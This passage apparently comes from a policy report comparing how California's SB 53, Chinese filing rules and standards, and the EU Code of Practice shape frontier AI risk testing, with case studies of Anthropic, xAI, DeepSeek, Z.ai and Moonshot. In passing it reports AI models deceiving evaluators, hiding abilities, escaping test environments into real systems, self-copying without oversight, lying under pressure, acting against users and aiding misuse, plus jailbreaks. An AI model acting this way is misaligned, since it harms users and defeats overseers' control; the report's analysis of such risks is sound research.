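The accord creates no legal requirement. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described it as only "a start" and that its text leaves room for future laws.

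In the deterrence model, the accord's penalty F is zero and only the reputational loss L remains. The accord may still carry some indirect legal risk. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. Attorneys general can sue over deceptive claims, so a firm that advertises an outside audit it never commissioned could be sued even though no law required the audit.

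### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and its duties took effect on 1 January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI.

The law applies to "frontier developers", defined as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. According to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), the law defines the catastrophic risks it covers as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

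Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A small developer's report need only cover basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses. A large developer's report must also cover its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, review it every year, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

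Frontier developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and deception by a model counts if it subverts the developer's controls and materially increases catastrophic risk. This definition is narrow enough that a model's break-in to another company's computers might not qualify if nobody was hurt. Under the European Code, developers must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days whether or not anyone is hurt.

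The law also protects employees who report dangers, which raises the chance that the state learns of a breach. From 2027 the state will publish anonymised summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports.

### How far SB 53 compels a given test

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, and to follow that description, but it does not list specific tests. Suppose one firm promises in its framework to run a laboratory trial with novices before each major release, and another promises to "consider relevant evidence" about biological risk. The first firm would break the law by skipping the trial, while the second could comply by running a few sets of written questions. The testing that SB 53 requires therefore depends on what each developer chooses to promise, and a cautious lawyer would advise promising less.

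In early 2026, The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with its February release of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cyber capability as high, and the group argued that the company's framework therefore required safeguards against misaligned behaviour that OpenAI had not applied. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, and that the framework's wording had been ambiguous. The dispute concerned safeguards, but the same argument would apply if a company skipped a test that its framework required. Before 2026, departing from the framework would have embarrassed the company, but now it can also violate state law.

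Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires evaluation with state-of-the-art methods, so a regulator can object that a firm's tests are too weak. California's attorney general can object that a framework lacks a required topic, that a firm has not followed its framework, or that a statement in it is false or misleading, but has no general power to demand a better test.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure* (2025), SB 53 puts the information on developers' websites, whereas in the EU it goes to regulators. California's law is therefore more likely than the EU's to change ratings that rely on public documents, even if the EU's does more to change what firms test.

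### What firms published to comply

Davis Wright Tremaine explains that developers comply with the reporting duty if their system cards already include the required information. For these developers, the law added little beyond requiring a framework in the right form and some reports to the state.

Anthropic responded to the law in December 2025 by publishing a Frontier Compliance Framework covering cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control. The company said the law largely matched practices it had followed since 2023 under its existing safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The new framework mostly restated old commitments, but the state could now enforce them.

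xAI is a better test of whether SB 53 adds anything because its records are less extensive. But it had already reported on dangerous capabilities before Newsom signed the bill, and the harmful manipulation covered in its April 2026 card falls outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk. On this evidence, SB 53 has made existing practice harder to abandon, but there is no evidence that it caused a developer to run a new kind of dangerous-capability evaluation.

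### Testing below the Californian threshold

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold in SB 53. These included some models that advanced the frontier, and many had used considerably less, according to the passage quoted by a user of the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). The same post relays a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. SB 53 also counts that stage, so Kaplan's figure can be compared with the law's threshold.

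SB 53 does not require a transparency report or a published risk assessment for a model below its threshold. Anthropic nonetheless publishes long system cards, so for most of its 2026 models, the testing described in those cards went beyond what California required.

In a reply to backslashN, another user, Vladimir Nesov, notes that "most" is consistent with the largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. One such model is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer with a duty to publish a framework. The EU threshold is lower, at 10^25 operations. A model with 100 billion active parameters reaches it after about 17 trillion training tokens, but needs about 167 trillion to reach California's. Many Claude models probably fall between the two thresholds, where Article 55 applies and SB 53 doesn't, so European law may require testing that California law does not.

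Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, is a clearer example because no law on frontier AI in the United States or the EU required its risk tests when Anthropic ran them. Anthropic released the model in February 2025 with a system card that reported tests for biological, cyber and autonomy risks. The company told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that it was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note by Mollick quoted by the blogger Simon Willison (2025). The 2023 order had been revoked by then and would not have covered the model anyway. SB 53 was not yet law, and the EU's duties would not apply for more than five months.

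Anticipation of the European rules could explain some of that testing, but it is less convincing as a full explanation because Anthropic had published similar tests of Claude 3 in March 2024, before the AI Act entered into force. Law alone cannot account for those tests, although we cannot tell from this case how much community ties mattered and how much the commercial value of a reputation for safety did.

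SB 53's compute threshold also fails to explain why Anthropic publishes far more than xAI. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took several times 10^26 operations to train. If xAI's 2026 models are of similar size, the law covers xAI's releases more fully than Anthropic's. The threshold cannot explain differences among Chinese firms either, because the Chinese models whose compute outsiders can estimate are even further below it. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, at 4.8 × 10^24 operations, would need about 20 times as much training compute to qualify.

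Anthropic thinks the 10^26 threshold is too high. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said the company called that figure a starting point when it supported SB 53 and has proposed 10^25 since June 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish said that relying on the higher figure had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. He expected a lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because it trains its models more efficiently. A firm that asks for wider coverage of its own models is unlikely to be testing only for fear of a Californian fine. But the change would require little new of Anthropic, which already publishes most of what the law would demand, and it would also bind Anthropic's competitors.

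Compute may also be becoming a less useful measure of danger. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost identical results in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Walker (2026), in *Anthropic reveals internal Claude training data and questions AI progress metrics*, attributes the gains to reinforcement learning. As developers get more capability from each operation, a compute threshold will miss increasingly capable models unless lawmakers lower it. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and may recommend changes.

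### Penalties in California and Europe

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, depending on its severity. The table compares this limit with the EU's for firms of three sizes. The EU's limit is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For simplicity, the table treats one euro as equal to one dollar.

| Annual revenue | EU maximum fine | California maximum per violation | Californian violations that would equal the EU maximum |
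|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $15 million | $1 million | 15 |
| $10 billion | $300 million | $1 million | 300 |
| $100 billion | $3 billion | $1 million | 3,000 |

For a firm with annual revenue of $10 billion, one Californian penalty is at most $1 million, or 0.01% of revenue. If proper testing costs this firm $3 million a year and it ignores its reputation, the European fine makes compliance worthwhile when the probability of the maximum penalty exceeds 1%. A single Californian penalty would not make compliance worthwhile even if punishment were certain. For that, the state would have to prove several violations, or the firm would have to care about bad publicity.

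Publishing tests that a firm has already run costs much less than running new ones. If preparing the documents costs $200,000, a 20% chance of the maximum Californian penalty is enough to justify the expense. Fines of this size can be reason enough for a developer to write up its work, but they are a weak reason to start expensive new trials. The EU can also order a model off the market, which SB 53 does not provide for.

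### New York's law and federal attempts to override the states

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a risk that would have been difficult to judge without testing. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition of amendments that replaced most of it with duties close to California's. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original bill. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so it can have influenced testing so far only if developers anticipated it.

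Federal politicians have tried several times to override state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing them, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 in July. An attempt to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill failed later that year. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept burdensome ones. An executive order cannot override a state law, which takes an act of Congress or a court ruling.

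SB 53 still seems to be in force. National Law Review listed its duties as in effect in July 2026, and in November WilmerHale was still telling companies to check their commitments against state and local law. Congress does not appear to have passed an override by early December. But a developer deciding whether to build a costly testing programme around SB 53 must allow for the possibility that the law will not last. The European duties would remain even if Congress overrode every state's law, and they apply to American models at a tenth of SB 53's compute threshold.

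## What Chinese rules test for, and what Chinese developers test

A Chinese developer must satisfy a government regulator before it offers a chatbot to the public in China. Neither California nor the EU requires this. The developer must also test the model extensively, but the tests mostly measure how often the model produces forbidden content, so a firm can pass them without learning whether its model could help someone make a weapon or break into a power grid.

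### How the filing procedure works

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect in August 2023, cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". In practice, this includes nearly every public chatbot and image generator, even those that customers reach through an API.

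The measures say little about how filing works. A fuller account comes from Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous writer who interviewed Chinese lawyers in the spring of 2024. For a public chatbot, the usual sequence is as follows:

1. The developer registers its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. This step is largely a formality.
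2. It then prepares a second, more demanding filing for the model itself. The documents include a security self-assessment, the user agreement, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It gives the provincial office of the CAC test accounts, so that officials or their contractors can try the model before launch.
4. If the officials are dissatisfied, the developer adjusts the model and they test it again.
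5. Once they accept the filing, the CAC adds the service to a public list. Officials stay in touch with the developer after launch.

The lawyers disagreed about some details, such as whether provincial offices run their own tests, and described a procedure that kept changing. The basic structure seems to have lasted, since Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) still describes a "dual filing". The CAC does not publish the questions its testers ask. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected content security to be the main concern.

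Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who say that many firms now merely register their assessments, while Matt Sheehan says that officials have withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. In Bit Wise's account, which is closer to Sheehan's, a developer can't formally fail but may have to repeat the tests for a long time.

By March 2025 the CAC had accepted filings for 346 services, including DeepSeek's, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). The news service MLex (2025) put the total at 439 by the end of June. The CAC doesn't report unsuccessful filings, so outsiders can't calculate a pass rate.

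In the deterrence model, the probability of detection p is close to 1 for a well-known chatbot, because officials can easily check whether it is on their list. The penalty is also large. The measures let the authorities suspend a service if its provider refuses to correct a violation or the circumstances are serious, and a suspended firm could lose its whole domestic market. Chinese developers therefore have high legal exposure for the risks that the filing covers.

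### Internal models, foreign sales and published weights

Article 2 exempts firms that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A developer can therefore train a powerful model and use it internally for months without filing, whereas SB 53 also covers internal use.

The same article does not cover services sold only abroad. Bit Wise suggests that some firms may launch overseas first while they wait for approval at home. Article 20 allows the authorities to block foreign services that reach mainland users.

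The measures don't mention published weights. They define a provider as anyone who uses generative AI to provide a service, including through a programming interface. Putting weights on a download site is not obviously a service, so publication alone probably doesn't require a filing. The duty to file would fall on whoever runs the model for the mainland public. *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration*, by AppInChina, which sells help with market entry, similarly advises that a firm deploying an open-source model independently for public use is likely to need a full filing.

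DeepSeek therefore had to file for its chatbot, but the measures did not require approval before it released its weights. This gap matters because DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai (Zhipu) and Moonshot have published the weights of leading models. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University, argue that China lacks adequate ways to assess the risks of open-source models. They propose a permanent centre to do so, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the safety organisation Concordia AI.

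### What the national standard measures

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) sets out the tests in detail. This national standard, GB/T 45654, took effect on 1 November 2025. The prefix GB/T means that it is recommended, not compulsory. However, developers have good reason to follow it because, according to its introduction, it supports the filing of public services. DeepSeek and Alibaba's cloud company helped draft it.

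The standard lists 31 risks in five categories. A developer must write test questions about all of them.

| Category | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, obscenity, harmful false information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Breach of intellectual property, disclosure of trade secrets | 20 |
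| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, harm to health | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or unreliable medical or financial content | 20 |

The bank must hold at least 2,000 questions. The minimums in the table add up to 1,130, so the developer can choose the subjects of the other 870. The developer also needs at least 500 questions the model should refuse and 500 it should answer. The questions it should answer cover China's political system, history, culture and heroes, among other subjects, so a developer can't pass by making its model refuse every sensitive question.

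| Test | Minimum random sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Answers contain none of the 31 risks | 1,000 questions judged by people, and 1,000 by software | At least 90% pass |
| Model refuses what it should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Model answers what it should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The developer must also check its training data. It may not use a source if more than 5% of the sampled content is "illegal and unhealthy", and human reviewers must find at least 96% of a random sample of 4,000 items acceptable. It should keep a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords and update it weekly. The 90% pass rate and the 5% limit on data sources appear in the main text of the standard. The other figures come from an appendix labelled "for reference", which gives a developer some freedom to use different methods.

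The list of 31 risks doesn't mention biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A developer could include questions about weapons under terrorism or national security, but it doesn't have to. Even if it did, the pass rates would permit serious failures. Suppose a bank of 2,000 questions includes 50 on terrorism, all about making biological weapons. If a model answered those 50 with usable instructions and everything else acceptably, 97.5% of its answers would be acceptable. The model could also pass the refusal test. If 20 of the 500 questions concerned terrorism and the model refused all the others, it would refuse 96% of the questions in a sample with the same proportions.

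A more basic difference is that the standard measures how a model normally responds, while a dangerous-capability evaluation measures what the model can do when someone gets past its refusals. A model that can explain how to make a pathogen will pass the Chinese test if it normally refuses to do so.

The standard does address some security problems. Developers must look for backdoors (hidden behaviours that a secret trigger activates), monitor inputs for attacks and set up a process for reassessing a model after important updates. These duties protect the service from attackers, but a developer can meet them without learning whether the model itself could carry out attacks effectively.

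CSET, the Georgetown University centre that translated the standard, questions how far officials can enforce its stricter measures when Chinese firms compete so hard and release models so quickly. Political priorities help to explain the standard's content. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) traces the CAC's approach back to its earlier rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, which treated control over information as the main purpose of AI regulation.

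### Frameworks and commitments that do not bind

Chinese officials have discussed severe risks in increasing detail, mostly in documents that carry no penalties. The main document is the AI Safety Governance Framework from TC260, the national committee that also prepared the standard. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the committee said in the first version, in September 2024, that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself and seek power. In Version 2.0, a year later, it warned of a sudden leap in intelligence and added preventing loss of control as a principle.

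Version 2.0 also warned that open-source models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. But the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the technical response unsatisfying, because it was a single line stating that assessment of security flaws spreading from such models "should be strengthened". That line does not specify a test for developers to run.

TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026, as Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported. The framework describes models that deceive their evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions. It also warns that AI lets unskilled attackers carry out complex cyberattacks, and that agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) may start attacks nobody asked for. One passage mentions models that escaped a test environment and broke into real systems, which matches the accidents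 that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that summer. Frontier risk testing elsewhere covers these subjects, but the framework is non-binding guidance. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* had already described the yearly updates as a way for the CAC to keep its influence without issuing new binding rules.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a set of voluntary AI Safety Commitments. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares them with the commitments developers made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, which Zhipu was the only Chinese firm to sign at the time. Both include red-teaming for severe threats and openness about what models can do. The Seoul commitments also include defining risk thresholds and saying what the developer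 will do if a model crosses them. The Chinese commitments have no equivalent, so a signatory could release a model after an alarming test result without breaking its promise.

The Chinese commitments are self-regulation, although an industry alliance guided by a ministry organised them. Singer notes that binding rules on algorithms and deepfakes followed the same alliance's earlier pledges. A company that expects binding rules to follow again has some reason to start testing early.

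Sources disagree on whether firms have kept these promises. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) found that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, and that DeepSeek was missing from a second round of the Chinese ones in July 2025. A reader commenting on the article called this misleading, saying that the second round was only a plan for future work and that DeepSeek and others had just disclosed how they were carrying out the first. Such disclosures would show that firms had reported to the alliance, but not that they had tested for weapons or loss-of-control risks.

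New rules in 2026 came closer to addressing severe risks but did not require tests for them. In May the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. The Straits Times reports that the guidelines require developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and list "operational loss of control" as a risk. These provisions concern control over agents in use more than evaluation of a model before release. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, TC260 also published a 90-page research report on agents that identifies 11 security threats but focuses on near-term problems such as data leaks.

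TC260 set up a working group on AI safety in March 2026. Its chair, Zhou Bowen, directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory and called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" at its first meeting. Yet the committee's published priorities for the year included agent safety, safeguards and data protection, but no standard for dangerous-capability evaluations. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law provides for better risk monitoring but creates no new binding duties for developers, as AI Safety in China explains. Two groups of legal scholars have proposed AI laws that address extreme risks, but their drafts have no legal force. A Foreign Ministry official said in August that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation.

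In an interview summarised in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, Zhang Linghan, a law professor involved in these debates, said that Chinese regulation of frontier AI doesn't require regular red-teaming and relies mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and timely reports to the government.

### Tests by state-backed institutes and safety groups

Much of the published testing of Chinese models comes from outside the companies that built them. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, released evaluations of 15 models in July 2025. Two came from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family and four from Zhipu's GLM family. CAICT assigned each to one of four classes:

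| Risk class | Models |
|---|---|
| Controllable | 1 |
| Low | 3 |
| Medium | 9 |
| High | 2 |

AI Safety in China reports that CAICT's safety evaluations of models that write code found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. These evaluations are closer to frontier risk testing than the national standard is, but weak safeguards matter much less in a model that isn't good at hacking. The risk classes alone don't show how much damage a model could help to cause. ChinAI adds that CAICT anonymises most of its results, so they put little public pressure on any one developer.

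In February 2026 CAICT expanded its benchmark to include deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. The tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of this list. Companies register for the tests and receive certificates, so participation looks voluntary, and a firm that expects a bad result can choose not to register. In its safety report, CAICT ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term.

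Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, went further in July 2025, when it and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, along with test results for Chinese and foreign models. Elmgren and colleagues say that Chinese evaluators had previously paid limited attention to strategic deception, automated AI research and weapons of mass destruction. The laboratory used Inspect, AISI's testing software. Chang and Hsiao report that it included two DeepSeek models in its study and warned that AI systems might copy themselves to other machines without human oversight.

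No Chinese rule required this work, and Concordia AI belongs to the safety community, so the case fits the community-ties explanation well. But Shanghai AI Laboratory is a research institute and faces less commercial pressure than DeepSeek or Alibaba. Its conduct shows that Chinese researchers can run and publish such tests under Chinese law, but not that a company with a product to launch would do the same.

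### Tests by the developers

DeepSeek published some of its own safety tests in a report accompanying its paper on the R1 model, which appeared in *Nature* in September 2025. The tests covered harmful content, performance in several languages and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards). DeepSeek rated the model's built-in safety as moderate. It conceded that a jailbroken R1 could produce dangerous material such as plans for making explosives, and that better reasoning could make such plans more practical. Most of the tests resemble those in the national standard more than a dangerous-capability evaluation.

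The frontier risk evaluation that Chang and Hsiao mention would be more relevant, but it is unpublished, so outsiders can't assess it. There is even less evidence about Alibaba. It signed the December 2024 commitments and CAICT tested its models, but neither fact shows what testing the company does itself.

Z.ai and Moonshot provide better evidence because both acted publicly on the cyber abilities of particular models. In August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find software vulnerabilities. It said it would delay publishing the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its controls. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026) reports that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but came third behind them on a test of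 exploiting real flaws. Z.ai first gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes them as taking part in the safety evaluation.

Z.ai had a commercial reason to publish these scores, since a high result advertises the model to security teams. The delay is harder to explain commercially. But two weeks is short, well under the European Code's 20 business days, and Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people used or modified the weights afterwards.

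Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, which had scored 33%. If a model is only taught to refuse, people who download the weights can recover its hacking knowledge by disabling the refusals. They can't do that when the material was removed from training, though they can train the model on similar material themselves.

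To report this effect, Moonshot had to measure a dangerous ability, and the result is relevant to how it built the model. This is a clearer example of frontier risk testing than anything DeepSeek or Alibaba has published, but it concerns only cyberattacks. Neither Moonshot's change nor Z.ai's delay shows that either company tests whether its models could help someone build biological weapons or could escape human control.

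### Whether Chinese firms test only what the law asks

This record may suggest that Chinese firms test what their law requires and little else. The filing system supports that reading, since hundreds of services have gone through a procedure whose standard calls for thousands of questions on subjects that developers elsewhere have little reason to test. Neither community ties nor foreign customers would lead a firm to measure how often its chatbot violates socialist core values. The law clearly can produce testing when officials check before launch and can keep a product off the market.

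This doesn't establish that the lack of a law explains the missing dangerous-capability evaluations, since weak community ties or less capable models would lead to the same gap. Z.ai and Moonshot also measured cyber abilities and changed their plans, though no binding rule required it. Both did so once their models became good at hacking, which suggests that capability matters. Z.ai, which signed the Seoul commitments, has stronger ties than most Chinese developers, but there is no comparable sign of such ties for Moonshot.

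Non-legal pressure may also have played a part. AISI found in August 2026 that Moonshot's Kimi K3 could get around the limits of a test environment, and TC260's third framework highlighted cyberattacks a month before Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared. Z.ai announced its delay a month before the framework came out, so the framework can't have prompted it, though the company may have known what officials were thinking.

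Alternatively, Chinese firms may test more than they publish. Companies send self-assessments to the CAC but don't have to make them public, CAICT withholds most developers' names, and firms that publicize their models' dangers may alarm regulators and investors. The report about DeepSeek is consistent with this explanation. If the explanation is right, comparisons based on published documents understate Chinese testing, perhaps more for some firms than for others.

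But the unpublished files could consist almost entirely of the content tests that the standard describes, so secrecy by itself isn't evidence of frontier risk testing. A single anonymous account of an evaluation of unknown scope can't show that the files contain more. Both readings could also be true, if a firm runs content tests for the regulator and a few cyber or weapons tests for its own use. The Chinese cases are therefore good evidence that a strictly enforced rule produces the tests it names, but poor evidence of how many other tests a firm runs when no rule requires them.

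## Developers that signed or refused the European code, before and after

Comparing firms in China, California and Europe mixes the effect of their different laws with other differences between those places. The European Code of Practice allows a comparison under one law, because some developers signed it in the summer of 2025 and others refused. If signing made firms test more, the signatories' testing should have grown faster than the refusers' after August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began.

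### Who signed

As of September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole Code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, along with smaller developers such as Aleph Alpha and Cohere. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai were not on the list.

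Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported about 26 signatories on 1 August 2025, and the European Commission listed 28 in April 2026. A later version of the Commission's list shows that by 1 August 2026, the day before enforcement began, eight of those had left and one had joined. The eight were small organisations such as Accexible and Lawise, and the Commission did not say why they left. No major developer appears to have joined or withdrawn since.

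Most of the 21 signatories took on no testing duty, because few of them build models with systemic risk. Fastweb, an Italian telecoms company, will have no testing to do under the code if it never trains such a model.

### The reasons they gave

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the scope of the AI Act, but he did not single out the testing requirements. His claim about scope has some basis, since Article 55 mentions neither 20 business days for outside testers nor a list of four risks that every signatory must assess. But refusing to sign leaves a firm with more legal uncertainty about testing, because it has to work out for itself what "state of the art" evaluation means.

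xAI said on 31 July that it supported AI safety and would sign the safety chapter. It called the copyright provisions an overreach and said that other parts of the Act and the Code would badly harm innovation. xAI's objection therefore had nothing to do with frontier risk testing, and it accepted the part of the Code that asks for the most of it.

Some signatories had reservations too. Google's Kent Walker said on 30 July that the company would sign in the hope that the Code would give Europeans access to good AI tools, but he warned that departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, joined other European business leaders in asking for a two-year pause in parts of the Act, and within days Mistral said it would sign the Code. OpenAI announced on 11 July that it intended to sign, and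 linked the decision to its plans to expand in Europe. Anthropic said the Code reflected transparency and safety principles it had long supported.

The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) offered firms a more practical reason to sign, namely more predictable enforcement and less paperwork. A developer that already tested its models and wrote long system cards could get these benefits with little extra work. The large Chinese developers do not appear to have explained why they did not sign. The safety chapter would have brought them little benefit in 2025, when their models with known training compute fell below the EU threshold.

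### Why a signature is a weak measure of legal exposure

Article 55 binds developers that refused the Code as well as those that signed it. In its first requests for information, the AI Office expected every provider to have either signed the Code or complied with its three chapters another way, as Mätzler explains.

Signing may slightly lower a firm's legal exposure, because the Commission is lenient towards signatories. But it doesn't protect firms from scrutiny, since the two that the Commission has pressed hardest in public, OpenAI and Anthropic, both signed. According to Uuk, when the Commission sent follow-up questions about the incidents of summer 2026, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

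This creates a problem for any comparison of signatories and refusers. Suppose that a signatory's testing changes for three reasons: trends that affect the whole industry (T), the Act itself (A) and the act of signing (S). A refuser's testing changes only because of T and A. Subtracting one from the other gives

(T + A + S) − (T + A) = S

Comparing developers that signed the code with those that refused cancels out the effect of the Act, because it applies to both groups. Even if signing had been random, the comparison would measure only what signing adds to the law. To learn about the effect of the Act itself, we have to look at how each developer changed over time.

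### xAI

xAI's record before August 2025 was thin. In February of that year, xAI (2025) issued a draft safety framework that applied only to future models "not currently in development", and promised an updated version within three months. It missed that deadline by more than three months. Grok 4 came out on 9 July without a system card, and xAI did not answer when Fortune (2025) asked whether one existed.

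On 20 August, 18 days after the European duties began, xAI published a finished framework and a card for Grok 4. According to the card, Grok 4 scored between 60% and 71% on a test of practical virology on which human experts averaged 22.1%. The card also covers chemistry, hacking and persuasion, and in it xAI notes that it evaluated the versions available to customers "including in the EU". This phrase suggests xAI had European readers in mind. But if Grok 4 was already on sale in the EU when the duties began, xAI had until August 2027 to comply.

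The framework's two numerical limits allowed xAI (2025) to deploy a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and lied in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Grok 4 met the MASK limit, lying in 43% of cases. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with the kind of misalignment that could cause a catastrophe. When a coding model exceeded the MASK limit soon afterwards, xAI released it anyway.

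The same framework shows that xAI had some community ties. It identified the critical steps in making a biological or chemical weapon with help from NIST, the research institute RAND, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium and SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics. It also built its test of restricted questions with SecureBio. xAI's ties were weaker than Anthropic's, but outside experts still influenced which dangers it tested for and how.

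The company's later cards cover different dangers. The table counts the named sets of tests in four of them.

| Model and date of card | Biology and chemistry | Cyber | Persuasion or manipulation | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, August 2025 | 3 | 2 | 1 | No separate section; honesty and sycophancy tests |
| Grok 4.20, April 2026 | 5 | 2 | 1 | Separate section, with an audit for sabotage and other behaviour |
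| Grok 4.5, July 2026 | 5 | 2 | None | No separate section; honesty and sycophancy tests |
| Grok 4.6, August 2026 | 7 | 4 | None | No separate section; honesty and sycophancy tests |

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), from November 2025, kept the structure of the first card and described a stronger filter on users' requests. The next step was larger. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that outside evaluators, whom it does not name, audited an early version for deception and scheming. xAI also ran its own audit, in which software builds scenarios that put the model under pressure and records how it behaves. Grok 4.20 acted against its user in 14% of the relevant scenarios, down from 23% for Grok 4. However, it cooperated with misuse in 32% of cases when an operator's instructions encouraged it, twice Grok 4's rate. A company that wanted only good publicity would have had reason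 to leave that figure out.

xAI built its audit on Petri 2.0, a tool that Anthropic researchers had released. This shows how work by the safety community can make testing cheaper for a developer with few links to it.

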